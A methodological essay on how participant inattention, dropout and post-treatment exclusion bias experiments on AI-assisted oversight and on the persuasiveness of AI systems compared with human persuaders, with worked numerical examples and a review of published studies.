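| | Jain and colleagues | Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | Vasconcelos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Checking facts online | Questioning a chatbot | Researching an AI's answer | Solving mazes |
| Bonus | An hour's pay for 80% accuracy | £6 if another AI improved by imitation | $15 per right answer | 50 cents instead of 1 cent per right answer |
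| Can effort settle the question? | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Almost always |
| Clear effect of the bonus? | No, apart from a borderline gain for people working alone | No | No | Yes, less over-reliance |

The most likely explanation is that careful effort gives a clear answer on mazes, because anyone who follows the path closely will see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, someone checking a sentence may find two web pages that disagree, and a participant with no legal training may study a contract question for a long time without seeing the flaw in the chatbot's argument.

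The maze bonus also gave people a better reason to check the AI's answers. A participant who expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, and knows that tracing the path will give her the answer, can expect checking to earn her an extra 10 cents a maze on average at the higher bonus rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment could earn a much larger bonus, but they had no assurance that research would make them more accurate than the AI.

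The results may also differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people accepted wrong suggestions. The other experiments mainly tested overall accuracy, which can stay the same if people reject more wrong suggestions but also more right ones.

Two more experiments support the view that incentives can reduce over-reliance under some conditions. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested several kinds of incentive on 180 participants. Those it calls dynamic reduced over-reliance and improved results, but static incentives led participants to pursue the reward at the expense of the task. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake. When they had advice, the money made them more accurate because they overrode the advice more often. Without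 advice, the money made no meaningful difference to accuracy. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, apparently by mistake, so this finding calls for some caution.

### Separating copying from judgement

The AI's accuracy on the exact questions in the study is the most useful figure a researcher can report, because it shows what a participant would have scored by copying every answer.

Researchers should also report participants' accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Help that improves accuracy when the AI is right without reducing it when the AI is wrong, as the quotations did in the DeepMind experiment, is more promising than help that raises the average by making people agree with the AI.

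Choosing questions so that the AI is right half the time removes any advantage from copying. But participants may notice that the AI is unreliable and start to ignore it, so the researcher learns little about how they would treat a system that is usually right. Researchers can also include a few questions on which the AI makes an obvious mistake, such as misquoting a clause visible on the screen. A participant who accepts several of these mistakes is probably not checking, though one who rejects them all may still copy when checking is harder.

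Researchers can also require judges to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of intervention reduced over-reliance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues note that people in the same work also became less willing to accept the AI's correct answers.

The most direct test of whether low effort inflates an assistance effect is to assign both the help and the bonus at random, run all four groups at the same time, and check whether the effect changes with the bonus. This takes far more data than measuring the assistance effect itself. An 80% chance of detecting a change from 6.0 to 3.5 points would require about 10,500 independent judgments per group. In the DeepMind experiment, each group without a bonus gave roughly 1,200 judgments on the 280 sentences.

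## Low effort in persuasion experiments

A judge who hasn't read a debate still has to pick a side. A participant who hasn't read an argument for charging cars to enter the town centre can simply give the same rating as before. If an AI system moves people who read its argument by 10 points, and 25% of participants don't read it, the researcher measures:

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5 points

In general, the measured effect is (1 − *s*) × *d*, where *s* is the low-effort share and *d* is the effect on people who take in the argument. Participants who click at random shrink the effect in the same way, because their ratings don't depend on what the AI wrote. Ahler and colleagues found the same kind of attenuation on MTurk and estimated that suspicious participants shrank an effect by 28%.

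Detecting an effect of 7.5 points takes about 1.8 times as many participants as detecting one of 10. The smaller figure can also mislead safety researchers, because it understates how persuasive the system is to people who read what it writes.

Low effort can occasionally inflate the measured effect. A participant may glance at the chat, see that the AI supports the charge, and raise her rating because she thinks the researchers want her to. Suppose 10% of participants do this and each adds 20 points, while the other 90% read the argument and move by 8. The measured effect is then 9.2 points, compared with 8 among those who read the argument.

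### Comparing a text with a chat

Inattention can make one format look more persuasive than another when both are equally persuasive to people who pay attention. Suppose a written argument and a chat each move attentive participants by 8 points. If 30% of participants ignore the text and 5% ignore the chat, the researcher measures an average effect of 5.6 points for the text and 7.6 for the chat. The chat looks 36% more persuasive only because more participants paid attention to it.

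*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with AI to static AI-written messages in a study of 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, and in most conditions they then discussed it with one of 19 language models. Some instead read a 200-word message written by an AI. With GPT-4o, the chat moved opinions by 2.9 points, or 41%, more than the message did. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%.

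Inattention alone could produce these differences if 29% of the people given GPT-4o's message and 34% of those given GPT-4.5's ignored it. This assumes that everyone took in the chat and that the two formats were equally persuasive to people who read them. Those shares are high but not absurd, since about a quarter of Prolific participants in the survey by Douglas and colleagues had apparently not taken in a 75-second video.

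The researchers recruited participants through Prolific between December 2024 and May 2025. Before assigning anyone to a condition, they gave everyone a short writing test and excluded people who failed, so the same standard applied to both formats. The test should have removed people who couldn't or wouldn't write a few sentences, but someone who passed could still skip a page of text a few minutes later.

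The chats provide better evidence of attention. Participants received a fixed fee and could stop after two exchanges with the AI, but they continued for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign of engagement, which seems reasonable, since a participant who cared only about her hourly wage would have stopped at two. We can't judge the attention of people who got the written message this way, because they had nothing to reply to.

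The chats also contained far more material than a 200-word message, which takes about a minute to read. Their advantage could therefore come from attention, the extra information or the AI's ability to answer objections. A researcher could narrow this down by asking both groups what the AI had argued, or by having the text group write a reply to the message, but would still have to decide whether holding people's attention counts as part of a chat's persuasive power.

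Denison (2026) appears to describe the same study in *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments*, a Prolific case study that doesn't name the client. Denison reports that Prolific recruited people from its waitlist to find enough UK participants, which suggests that some were new to the platform. The case study is weak evidence about the quality of the data because it advertises Prolific's services.

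### Participants who leave early

Some participants start a study but never give a final rating, which researchers call *attrition*. *Practical guide to dealing with attrition in political science experiments* reports that most people who run such experiments have ignored it.

Attrition is most harmful when it differs between conditions. Suppose half of the participants are interested in politics. Both a text and a chat would move interested participants by 10 points and the others by 2, so the average effect of each is 6 points. Everyone finishes the text, but 40% of the uninterested participants give up on the chat. Among those who remain, the chat's average effect is 7 points, so the chat appears more persuasive than the text.

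Making a format more demanding can bias the result in either direction. Bored participants who stay but don't read make the chat look less persuasive, while those who leave can make it look more persuasive.

In survey experiments, Coppock, Green and Porter (2026) assigned some people to watch as many as six persuasive videos and others to watch only a placebo video. Dropout differed between the groups, which distorted the estimated effects.

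In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a condition, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. The main conclusions stayed the same when the researchers replaced each missing final rating with that person's initial rating, as if the AI had not persuaded anyone who left.

That assumption may be too generous, since an annoying chat could push people away from the AI's position. But dropout this low would bias the estimate only slightly. If 3.5% of the treatment group left, and all of them had moved 20 points away from the AI's position, an apparent effect of 10 points would fall only to about 9. Dropout may have been low partly because participants could end the chat early and still finish the study.

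Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants dropped out after being matched with a partner. In the first two experiments, participants were less likely to drop out if their partner was an AI. The researchers therefore calculated *Lee bounds*, which show how much unequal dropout could have changed the result.

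Suppose 97% of the AI group and 94% of the human group finish. The researcher removes about 3% of those who finished in the AI group to equalize the completion rates. She first removes the people the AI persuaded most, which gives the lowest plausible estimate of its lead, then starts again and removes those it persuaded least, which gives the highest. The method assumes that everyone who finished with a human partner would also have finished with an AI. In these experiments, even the lowest estimate of the AI's lead was above zero.

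### Whether the human persuaders tried

The results of studies that compare AI with human persuaders also depend on how hard the humans work. Suppose a researcher pays people a flat £2 to write a paragraph in favour of the car charge. Writers who try move readers by 8 points, and those who dash off a sentence move them by 2. An AI system moves readers by 9. If 40% of the writers don't try, the humans average 5.6 points, and the AI's lead is 3.4 points instead of the 1 point it would be if everyone tried.

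An AI system has no reason to finish early, so this problem makes its lead look larger. Inattentive readers usually make the lead look smaller, because they shrink the effects of both kinds of persuader. If a quarter of the readers in this example skip what they are given, the lead falls from 3.4 points to about 2.6.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies find AI at least as persuasive as people while others find it less so, and attributes much of the variation to context. Part of that context may be how hard the human persuaders tried. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the humans in earlier studies often had no incentive to succeed, or earned as little as 50 cents for each person they persuaded.

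### A quiz with bonuses for both sides

Schoenegger and colleagues tried to prevent low effort by paying both the persuaders and the people they were trying to persuade. They recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned them to be persuaders or quiz takers. Each quiz had ten two-option questions, such as whether Darwin sailed on a ship called the *Beagle*. Some quiz takers worked alone, and others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a computer decided at random whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

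Every participant earned £5 for about 29 minutes. An extra £10 each went to the 50 most successful human persuaders, the 50 most accurate quiz takers with a partner, and the 25 most accurate quiz takers who worked alone.

| Quiz taker's partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

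Quiz takers working alone were right 70.2% of the time, so both Claude and human persuaders raised accuracy when they were truthful and lowered it when they weren't. Overall, quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human.

Low effort can make a persuader look stronger in a quiz, because a quiz taker who doesn't want to think can copy the persuader's answer, just as a judge can copy an AI helper. But copying can't explain all of Claude's influence. If some quiz takers had always copied Claude and the rest had ignored it, the copiers would have to be about 41% of quiz takers to produce the gain in accuracy when Claude was truthful, but only 22% to produce the loss when it wasn't. Quiz takers followed good advice more readily than bad advice, so at least some of them were weighing what they read.

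The bonuses gave the human persuaders something to gain from persuading people, but it is less clear whether they gave them enough reason to work hard. There were about 350 human persuaders, so roughly one in seven won the £10, and a typical persuader could expect about £1.40. Someone who doubted that she would finish near the top had little reason to make an extra effort.

The transcripts suggest that many human persuaders made little effort. They averaged 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, although each question lasted at least two minutes. When one quiz taker asked how confident her partner was that New Zealand lies south-east of Australia, the partner replied only "very". On the same question, Claude explained that the other option, "New Tasmania", doesn't exist.

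Short messages don't prove low effort, since some people type slowly or think a brief reply sounds more natural. Message length also didn't clearly explain Claude's advantage once the researchers accounted for its confident wording. Still, the humans probably could have written more.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each one after that. Fatigue among the human persuaders doesn't explain the lead, because they were as successful at the end of the quiz as at the start. If quiz takers had grown tired of reading, the human persuaders should have lost influence too. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers, and quiz takers trusted it less after seeing it defend something they were confident was false.

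In a follow-up with 559 new participants, DeepSeek v3 clearly beat the earlier human persuaders when arguing for wrong answers, but not overall. Humans who tried harder might have beaten DeepSeek and matched Claude.

### Tournament winners, debate champions and canvassers

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues did much more to get strong performances from the human persuaders. Besides untrained Prolific participants, they tested three groups of stronger persuaders on UK policy questions. Before the first experiment, they ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 people from Prolific and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

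| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained participants | £12 | £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | £24 | About £8 a conversation, plus prizes | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | £30 | About £8.50 a conversation, plus prizes | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | Prizes only | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

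The prizes ranged from £250 to £1,000 and went to the four best persuaders in each group. The debaters also chose the policy positions that everyone argued for, and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

The bonus per conversation was £15 multiplied by the persuader's effect as a fraction of the AI's. Someone half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50 for a conversation of about 15 minutes, and would have earned another £1.50 by reaching 60%. This is a much more direct reward than a one-in-seven chance of £10. However, the persuaders got no feedback on how much they had changed anyone's mind, so they couldn't easily tell which efforts were working.

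The AI's lead over the tournament winners was 2.6 points smaller than its lead over untrained participants. The winners had more skill and practice as well as better pay, so effort can explain only part of this difference. Even if effort explained all of it, and the winners were doing their best, low effort would account for only about a third of the AI's lead over the untrained group.

The researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average of 13.9 points. The highest was 9.9. If a few lazy people had dragged down the human average, the hardest-working persuaders should have come close to the AI. Because each person had only a limited number of conversations, the researchers adjusted unusual scores towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average,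 fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if every persuader had been as effective as the AI.

Next, the researchers let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against it, saw how far each of their conversations had moved someone's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. The researchers compared each group with the AI systems in its own experiment and found that the AI's lead had fallen from 6.0 points to 4.1.

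#### Slowing the AI to human speed

The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI systems write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before replying. These restricted systems were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted ones and did no better than the coached debaters.

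Low effort is an unlikely explanation for the AI's lead over the debaters, who produced about 34 words a minute while also reading and thinking. Their messages were shorter than the AI's mostly because of how fast a person can write. The rules also made it harder to use prepared material, since nobody could paste text and human persuaders couldn't type until their partner had replied. A campaigner who could use ready-made answers might do better.

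Inattention among the people being persuaded is harder to rule out. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply has time to open another window and lose interest. If that happened often, part of the AI's lead came from holding people's attention with faster replies. The researchers also tested a slowed AI, but they changed the length of its messages as well as the delay, so the effect of the delay alone can't be isolated.

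Hackenburg and colleagues think that the amount of information matters most. The slowed systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. Participants who talked to the slowed systems gave ratings about 12 points lower for how much they had learned and for how strong the arguments were, but only 6 points lower for enjoyment. They also stayed for as many exchanges as people who talked to the unrestricted AI. This is fair evidence against boredom as the main cause, though people who had stopped paying attention would also report learning less. An AI that wrote long messages after a long delay would test this better.

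### Shallow agreement and real money

Even participants who read every message may not think much about what they read. In both the 2025 and 2026 studies, AI systems were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. In the 2026 experiments, false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. This may be because people treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, someone who skims might be easier to persuade than someone who reads closely, and low effort would make the AI look more persuasive. But even a careful reader can't easily check 37 claims during a chat, so the result doesn't show that participants weren't trying.

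Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again, a median of ten months after the chats. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI kept at least as large a share of its original effect as the humans did.

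The researchers argue that inattentive answers or a wish to please them cannot easily explain an effect that lasted this long. This is a good argument for the 1.9 points that remained, but it applies less to the 11 that disappeared. Some of that lost effect may have come from polite answers, and some from real changes of mind that wore off.

The fourth experiment measured persuasion through donations, so participants who agreed just to be polite had to give up money. Participants talked about the charity Save the Children with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. A control group chatted about something else. Everyone then received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3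 pence more.

Letting participants keep a pound or donate any of it gives better evidence of persuasion than asking them to move a slider. Those who haven't read anything can keep the money, and those who want to please the researchers have to give some of it up. But participants can still look generous by donating only a few pence.

The canvassers had less to gain from each conversation than the debaters did. They earned £140 an hour whatever the outcome, though the best four could win prizes. They had also built their careers on talking with potential donors, and may have been less persuasive when typing to strangers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the AI was better at raising small donations in a text chat, but it doesn't show who would do better face to face.

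About four and a half months later, the researchers gave another £1 to each participant who returned. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people donated.

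## Removing low-effort participants from the data

Deleting participants who didn't seem to try can make the groups in an experiment less comparable, as can bored participants quitting a long chat. Even if everyone a researcher deletes really was careless, she may delete more people from one group than from the other, which can leave her estimate further from the truth than if she had kept them all.

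The risk of removing a careless participant depends on when she was careless. If a judge fails an attention check before the computer randomly assigns her to a group, the researcher can safely remove her, even after the study is over. Her group couldn't have caused the failure, so chance alone still decides who is in which group. *Post-treatment exclusion* is riskier because it removes participants for behaviour that the experimental condition could have changed, such as rushing when one group has more to read than the other.

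### How a time limit can create a false effect

Suppose 200 judges answer a question about a tenancy agreement. Half see only the agreement, and the other half also see an AI's arguments for each answer. The arguments make no difference to accuracy. In each group, 70 judges try and 80% of them are right, while the other 30 guess and half of them are right. Both groups score 71%, so the researcher would correctly conclude that the arguments had no effect.

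She then removes everyone who spent less than two minutes. This removes all 30 guessers who saw only the agreement, but only 10 of the 30 in the other group, because that group had to click through several extra pages.

| | Agreement only | Agreement and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all 100 judges | 71% | 71% |
| Guessers removed | 30 | 10 |
| Judges left | 70 | 90 |
| Right answers left | 56 | 66 |
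| Accuracy after exclusion | 80% | 73.3% |

The arguments now appear to lower accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, although the researcher removed nobody but guessers.

The same rule can hide a real benefit. If the arguments raise the accuracy of judges who try by 6 points, from 80% to 86%, the researcher measures a gain of 4.2 points when she keeps everyone and a loss of 2 points when she applies the time limit.

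The false effect comes from the guessers who remain. If a rule catches a share *k* of the guessers in a group, the share of guessers among those left is:

*r* = *s*(1 − *k*) / (1 − *sk*)

When the treatment has no real effect, the researcher measures a false one of (*r*₀ − *r*₁)(*a* − *g*), where *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the shares of guessers among the participants who remain in the control and treatment groups. If the rule catches the same share of guessers in both groups, the false effect disappears and exclusion helps. For example, a rule that caught half the guessers in each group would raise the measured benefit from 4.2 points to 4.9, closer to the true 6.

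A minimum time limit can also wrongly remove good judges. Rettig and Blom (2024) examined whether members of an online survey panel read a text, and found that response times are likely to misclassify fast readers as inattentive. Suppose one of two groups of judges gets extra text to read. Nobody guesses, and in both groups a fifth of judges read fast and are right 95% of the time, while the rest are right 75% of the time, so both groups score 79%. If the limit removes the fast readers only from the group with less to read, that group's score falls to 75%, and the extra text appears to raise accuracy by 4 points.

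Oversight researchers use rules of this kind. Recchia and colleagues excluded and replaced anyone who averaged under two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong. Half of their participants had extra arguments to read. If that reading time counted towards the average, careless participants in that half were less likely to fall below the limit. Replacing people restored the group sizes but may not have restored the balance between the groups, because the replacements faced the same rule.

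The distortion was probably small. The median participant took about seven minutes per question, so the limit is unlikely to have excluded many people. If the group with the arguments kept an extra 5% who guessed, its accuracy would have fallen by about 1 percentage point. If those people instead copied the chatbot, which was right 75% of the time, they would have raised the group's accuracy slightly.

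Liu and colleagues set a maximum reading speed of 400 words a minute for their debates. A limit like this adjusts for the length of the text. But they had deliberately padded some of the debates, and if judges are more likely to skim padded text, the limit would still remove more people from those debates than from the others.

### Why equal exclusion rates are not enough

*A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows why removing about the same number of people from each group does not guarantee that the groups remain comparable. A *manipulation check* is a question about the treatment, such as which side an article took.

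Their proof uses three equally common kinds of participant. Applied to a debate study, it might go like this:

- A third of judges always answer correctly, but pass the check only if they see the debate.
- Another third always answer wrongly, and pass the check only if they don't see the debate.
- The last third always answer wrongly and always pass the check.

The debate changes nobody's answer, and a third of the judges in each group fail the check. But after the researcher removes those who failed, the judges who saw the debate score 50% and the others score 0%.

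Aronow and colleagues also repeated a survey experiment on American attitudes to nuclear weapons, with about 2,700 people from MTurk. Participants read an article about a possible attack on an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory. In the three versions they analysed, a nuclear strike was 90% effective, while a conventional strike was 90%, 70% or 45% effective. Participants then had to say whether the article had described nuclear weapons as much more effective than conventional weapons, moderately more effective or equally effective.

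Two of the versions had almost the same failure rate, at 6.4% and 7.5%. But after the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the original study's, women made up 24.9% of those who failed in one version and 63.7% in the other. The gap is large, though both percentages are imprecise because only about 40 of the roughly 550 people in each version failed.

Removing participants who failed the check also changed the main result. Without them, support for a nuclear strike rose steadily as the conventional strike became less effective. With everyone included, support was almost the same in the 70% and 45% versions. According to Aronow and colleagues, those who failed the check had seen the "moderate" difference as a large one. Some of them may therefore have read the article carefully but disagreed with the researchers about what counts as moderate. In a debate study, a check that asks which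 side had the better evidence could also remove attentive judges.

A researcher can also compare the ages, education or politics of the people left in each group. A clear difference is a warning, but finding none doesn't show that the groups match, because they may differ in something she didn't measure, such as patience. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) add in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that a test can fail to find a difference because it is too weak.

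### A reversed result in real data

Montgomery and colleagues demonstrated the problem in an experiment on 1,234 MTurk participants in April 2017. Everyone read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. Half also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants then said how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office, on a four-point scale, and how liberal or conservative they thought she was.

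Most participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and the mention of Trump lowered support for Eid by 0.21 points. But when the researchers divided participants by how close they thought Eid's politics were to their own, the mention appeared to raise support by 0.26 points among those who saw her as close and to lower it by 0.46 points among the rest. Both results were statistically significant.

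The division was misleading because the mention of Trump had made Eid seem more conservative. The people who felt close to her after reading about Trump were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about him, so the researchers were comparing different kinds of people.

This experiment did not exclude careless participants, but an exclusion rule divides people in the same way and then discards one group. A researcher who kept only the people who felt close to Eid would have reported the opposite of the true effect.

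These practices are common in political science. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies published in three leading journals between 2012 and 2014. In 35 of them, researchers selected participants or adjusted the results using something the treatment could have affected. Researchers dropped or divided participants in this way in about a quarter of the 75 studies. Aronow and colleagues found 59 articles and 36 dissertations, from several fields, in which researchers dropped people after a manipulation check or a similar test.

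### Checks before assignment

The safest way to exclude careless people is to test them before assigning them to groups, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their writing test. A poor check at this point may remove careful people and let careless ones through, but it won't favour either group. Montgomery and colleagues recommend placing every attention check before assignment if the researcher plans to drop people who fail it. A later check can cause bias even if it is on an unrelated topic, because the treatment may have left one group more tired or more interested.

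Removing low-effort participants changes whom the result describes. If a researcher admits only people who pass a demanding reading test, she learns how debate works for people like them. Passing a test at the start also doesn't ensure that a judge will read a long transcript 15 minutes later.

Researchers can check attention on something closer to the real task by giving everyone the same short practice debate just before assigning them to conditions, and asking three factual questions about it. They can then compare the effect of the treatment among people who got none, one, two or three right, without removing anyone. If debate raises accuracy by 1 point among those who got none right and by 10 points among those who got all three, inattention may be shrinking the overall effect. If the effect is about 3 points at every level, inattention is a less likely explanation for a weak result.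 This comparison is only suggestive, because people who answer well may also be better educated or better at judging arguments.

*Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents* (Berinsky, Margolis and Sances, 2015) recommends attention checks for finding careless survey respondents. Aronow and colleagues credit Berinsky and colleagues with the idea of treating attention as a matter of degree and reporting results at each level. They consider this transparent, but warn that it brings back the original bias if researchers measure attention after the treatment.

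Early questions can also change how people respond to what follows. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off. Answering factual questions about a practice debate may make a judge read the next debate more closely. Leaving a few days between the two might not solve this, since Blackwell et al. cite evidence that some such effects last for weeks. Researchers can test for the problem by giving the practice debate to only a random half of participants.

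### Analysing everyone as assigned

In an *intention-to-treat analysis*, the researcher compares everyone assigned to one condition with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they read anything. In the tenancy example, this correctly gives zero when the arguments don't help. When the arguments raise the accuracy of judges who try by 6 points, it gives 4.2 points. The 4.2-point figure correctly describes how much the arguments would improve the accuracy of a group like this one, but it understates how much they help a judge who reads them.

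A researcher can sometimes estimate the effect on people who took in the treatment by dividing the average effect on the whole group by the share who took it in. If an AI's argument moves a group by an average of 7.5 points and 75% of the group read it, the effect on readers is 7.5 / 0.75, or 10 points. Statisticians call this the *complier average causal effect*. The calculation assumes that the treatment had no effect on people who didn't take it in. Aronow and colleagues warn that this may be false, since someone who fails a check may still have absorbed part of the message.

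The assumption is wrong when an AI helper gives an answer that judges can copy. In the earlier example, where 30% of judges copied a helper that was useless to everyone else, the measured effect was 10.5 points. Dividing by the 70% who tried gives 15 points, although the helper did not benefit them.

### Calculating the possible range

If a researcher wants to know the effect on attentive people but can only identify them after the treatment, she can calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest effects that fit her data. Aronow and colleagues derive bounds for people who would pass the attention check in either group. Each participant is in only one group, so the researcher can't tell who these people are and has to consider the extreme possibilities.

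In the tenancy example with no real effect, 70 judges passed the time limit with the agreement alone. Ten percent of the judges who saw the arguments failed it, so up to 10 of the 70 might have failed if they had seen the arguments too. The remaining 60 would have between 46 and 56 right answers, or 77% to 93%. By the same reasoning, up to 30 of the 90 who passed with the arguments might have failed without them, which would leave 60 with between 36 and 60 right answers, or 60% to 100%. The arguments could therefore have lowered accuracy by as much as 33 percentage points or raised it by as much as 23.

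The range narrows if the researcher assumes that everyone who passed with the agreement alone would also have passed with the arguments. Lee bounds rely on this kind of assumption, which seems reasonable when the arguments only add reading time. The effect then lies between a loss of 14 points and a gain of 14, a range that is still too wide to be useful.

Bounds were also largely uninformative in the nuclear weapons experiment, where the ranges for the different versions overlapped. Aronow and colleagues couldn't calculate them for the original study because they didn't know how many people its researchers had dropped. Researchers should therefore report exclusions separately for each group and keep collecting answers from people who fail a check.

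If people leave without answering, the researcher can bound the result by assuming that all the missing answers were right in one group and wrong in the other, then the reverse. If 5% of each group is missing and the remaining participants score the same in both groups, the true difference could be up to 5 points in either direction. Montgomery and colleagues also mention collecting answers from some of the people who left, which narrows the range but takes time and money.

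### Estimating the amount of guessing

A researcher can correct a group's score for guessing without deciding which individuals guessed. Suppose the judges in the tenancy example get 15% of very easy two-option questions wrong, which suggests that about 30% of their answers are guesses. The accuracy of judges who try is then:

*a* = (observed accuracy − *sg*) / (1 − *s*) = (71% − 15%) / 0.7 = 80%

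With separate estimates for the two groups, a difference in how much they guess no longer distorts the comparison.

This correction can be imprecise. With 300 independent answers to easy questions, the 95% confidence interval for the low-effort share runs from about 22% to 38%. The accuracy of judges who try could then be from 77% to 84%, even ignoring uncertainty about the 71%. Easy questions also fail to detect people who guess only on the hard ones. If an AI helper answers the easy questions correctly, judges can copy it and appear to be trying, so those questions need to appear without its answers.

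### What preregistration can fix

Recchia and colleagues *preregistered* their two-minute rule, which means they recorded it publicly before collecting the data. Preregistration stops researchers from trying time limits of one, two and three minutes and reporting whichever gives the most impressive result.

A biased exclusion rule is still biased if it is preregistered. In the tenancy example, the false loss of 6.7 points would appear even if the researcher had preregistered the time limit. She can preregister an analysis of all participants as the main one and an analysis after exclusions as a secondary one. If the results differ, readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the rule, though they can't tell from the difference alone whether carelessness or biased exclusion caused it.

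### The case for removing people

Keeping inattentive respondents in the data adds noise and makes a study more likely to find nothing, as Berinsky, Margolis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Using screeners to measure respondent attention on self-administered surveys*. According to *To be or not to be in the sample?*, some accounting researchers advise removing people who fail a manipulation check because this increases statistical power, while others warn that it undoes random assignment.

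Suppose a study needs 1,000 attentive judges to detect an effect. If 30% of participants guess, the measured effect shrinks to 70% of its true size, and the researcher needs about 2,040 recruits (1,000/0.7²) to detect it. If a perfect check removed the guessers before assignment, she would need only about 1,430 (1,000/0.7).

Keeping every participant in the data may also mean that the researcher doesn't measure what she wants to know. If she wants to know whether a person who reads a debate can spot the lie, the answers of judges who never read it don't help her. Montgomery and colleagues accept that the intention-to-treat effect may not match the research question well. That is a good reason to measure attention before assigning participants to groups, but excluding people after assignment can still bias the result, because those who remain may differ between the groups.

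Exclusion also tends to cause less bias when fewer people fail, as Aronow and colleagues found in simulations. If only 2% of judges guess, and a rule removes all of them from one group and none from the other, the false effect is about 0.6 points. On a well-screened platform, a researcher may reasonably decide that this bias matters less than the noise. She can also remove someone who took part twice under different accounts, as long as the treatment couldn't have affected who did this or who was caught.

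Researchers can try to make careless participants pay attention instead of simply keeping or dropping them. *Can we turn shirkers into workers?* (2016) investigates this option. Aronow and colleagues describe earlier work in which inattentive participants had to repeat a check until they read it properly, after which they behaved more like everyone else. They see potential benefits in doing this before the treatment. In a debate study, judges could repeat the questions about a practice debate until they got them right, and the computer would then assign them to a group.

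## Whether low effort is an error or part of what should be measured

If a fifth of the judges in a debate study guess, whether their guesses are an error depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. She may want to know what people can do when they try, which psychologists call *maximum performance*, or what people will do for a given fee and deadline, which is called *typical performance*.

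In the earlier example, guessing lowered the group's score from 80% to 74%. The lower score underestimates what people can do. It correctly predicts how a company's paid raters will do only if they also guess a fifth of the time. If they guess 40% of the time, they will score 68%, and the study's figure will be 6 points too high. Careless participants make a study realistic only if they are careless about as often as the people they stand in for, and in a similar way.

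Two cases show how much the purpose matters. In one, six specialists read a long report, partly written by an AI system, and decide whether a company can safely release a new model. In the other, thousands of contractors rate chatbot answers, and a company trains its chatbot on the ratings.

### Measuring people at their best

The case for treating low effort as an error is that the designers of an oversight system can train its judges and choose which ones to keep. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that most social science tries to understand people "in the wild", so any difference between the laboratory and ordinary life is a drawback. They see oversight as closer to engineering. Designers can train judges who need it and remove those who still give poor data, as long as removing them doesn't introduce too much bias. On this view, guessing by judges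 is a recruitment problem that the designers of a real system would fix.

Irving and Askell hope that researchers can find or train "superjudges", much as the Good Judgment Project found and trained good forecasters. In that project, some amateurs forecast world events better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, and brief training improved other people's forecasts even a year or two later. Irving and Askell also suspect that debate works for judges above some level of ability and fails for those below it, though they call this only an intuition. If they are right, a study that averages careful and careless judges could lead researchers to reject a method that would work with better judges.

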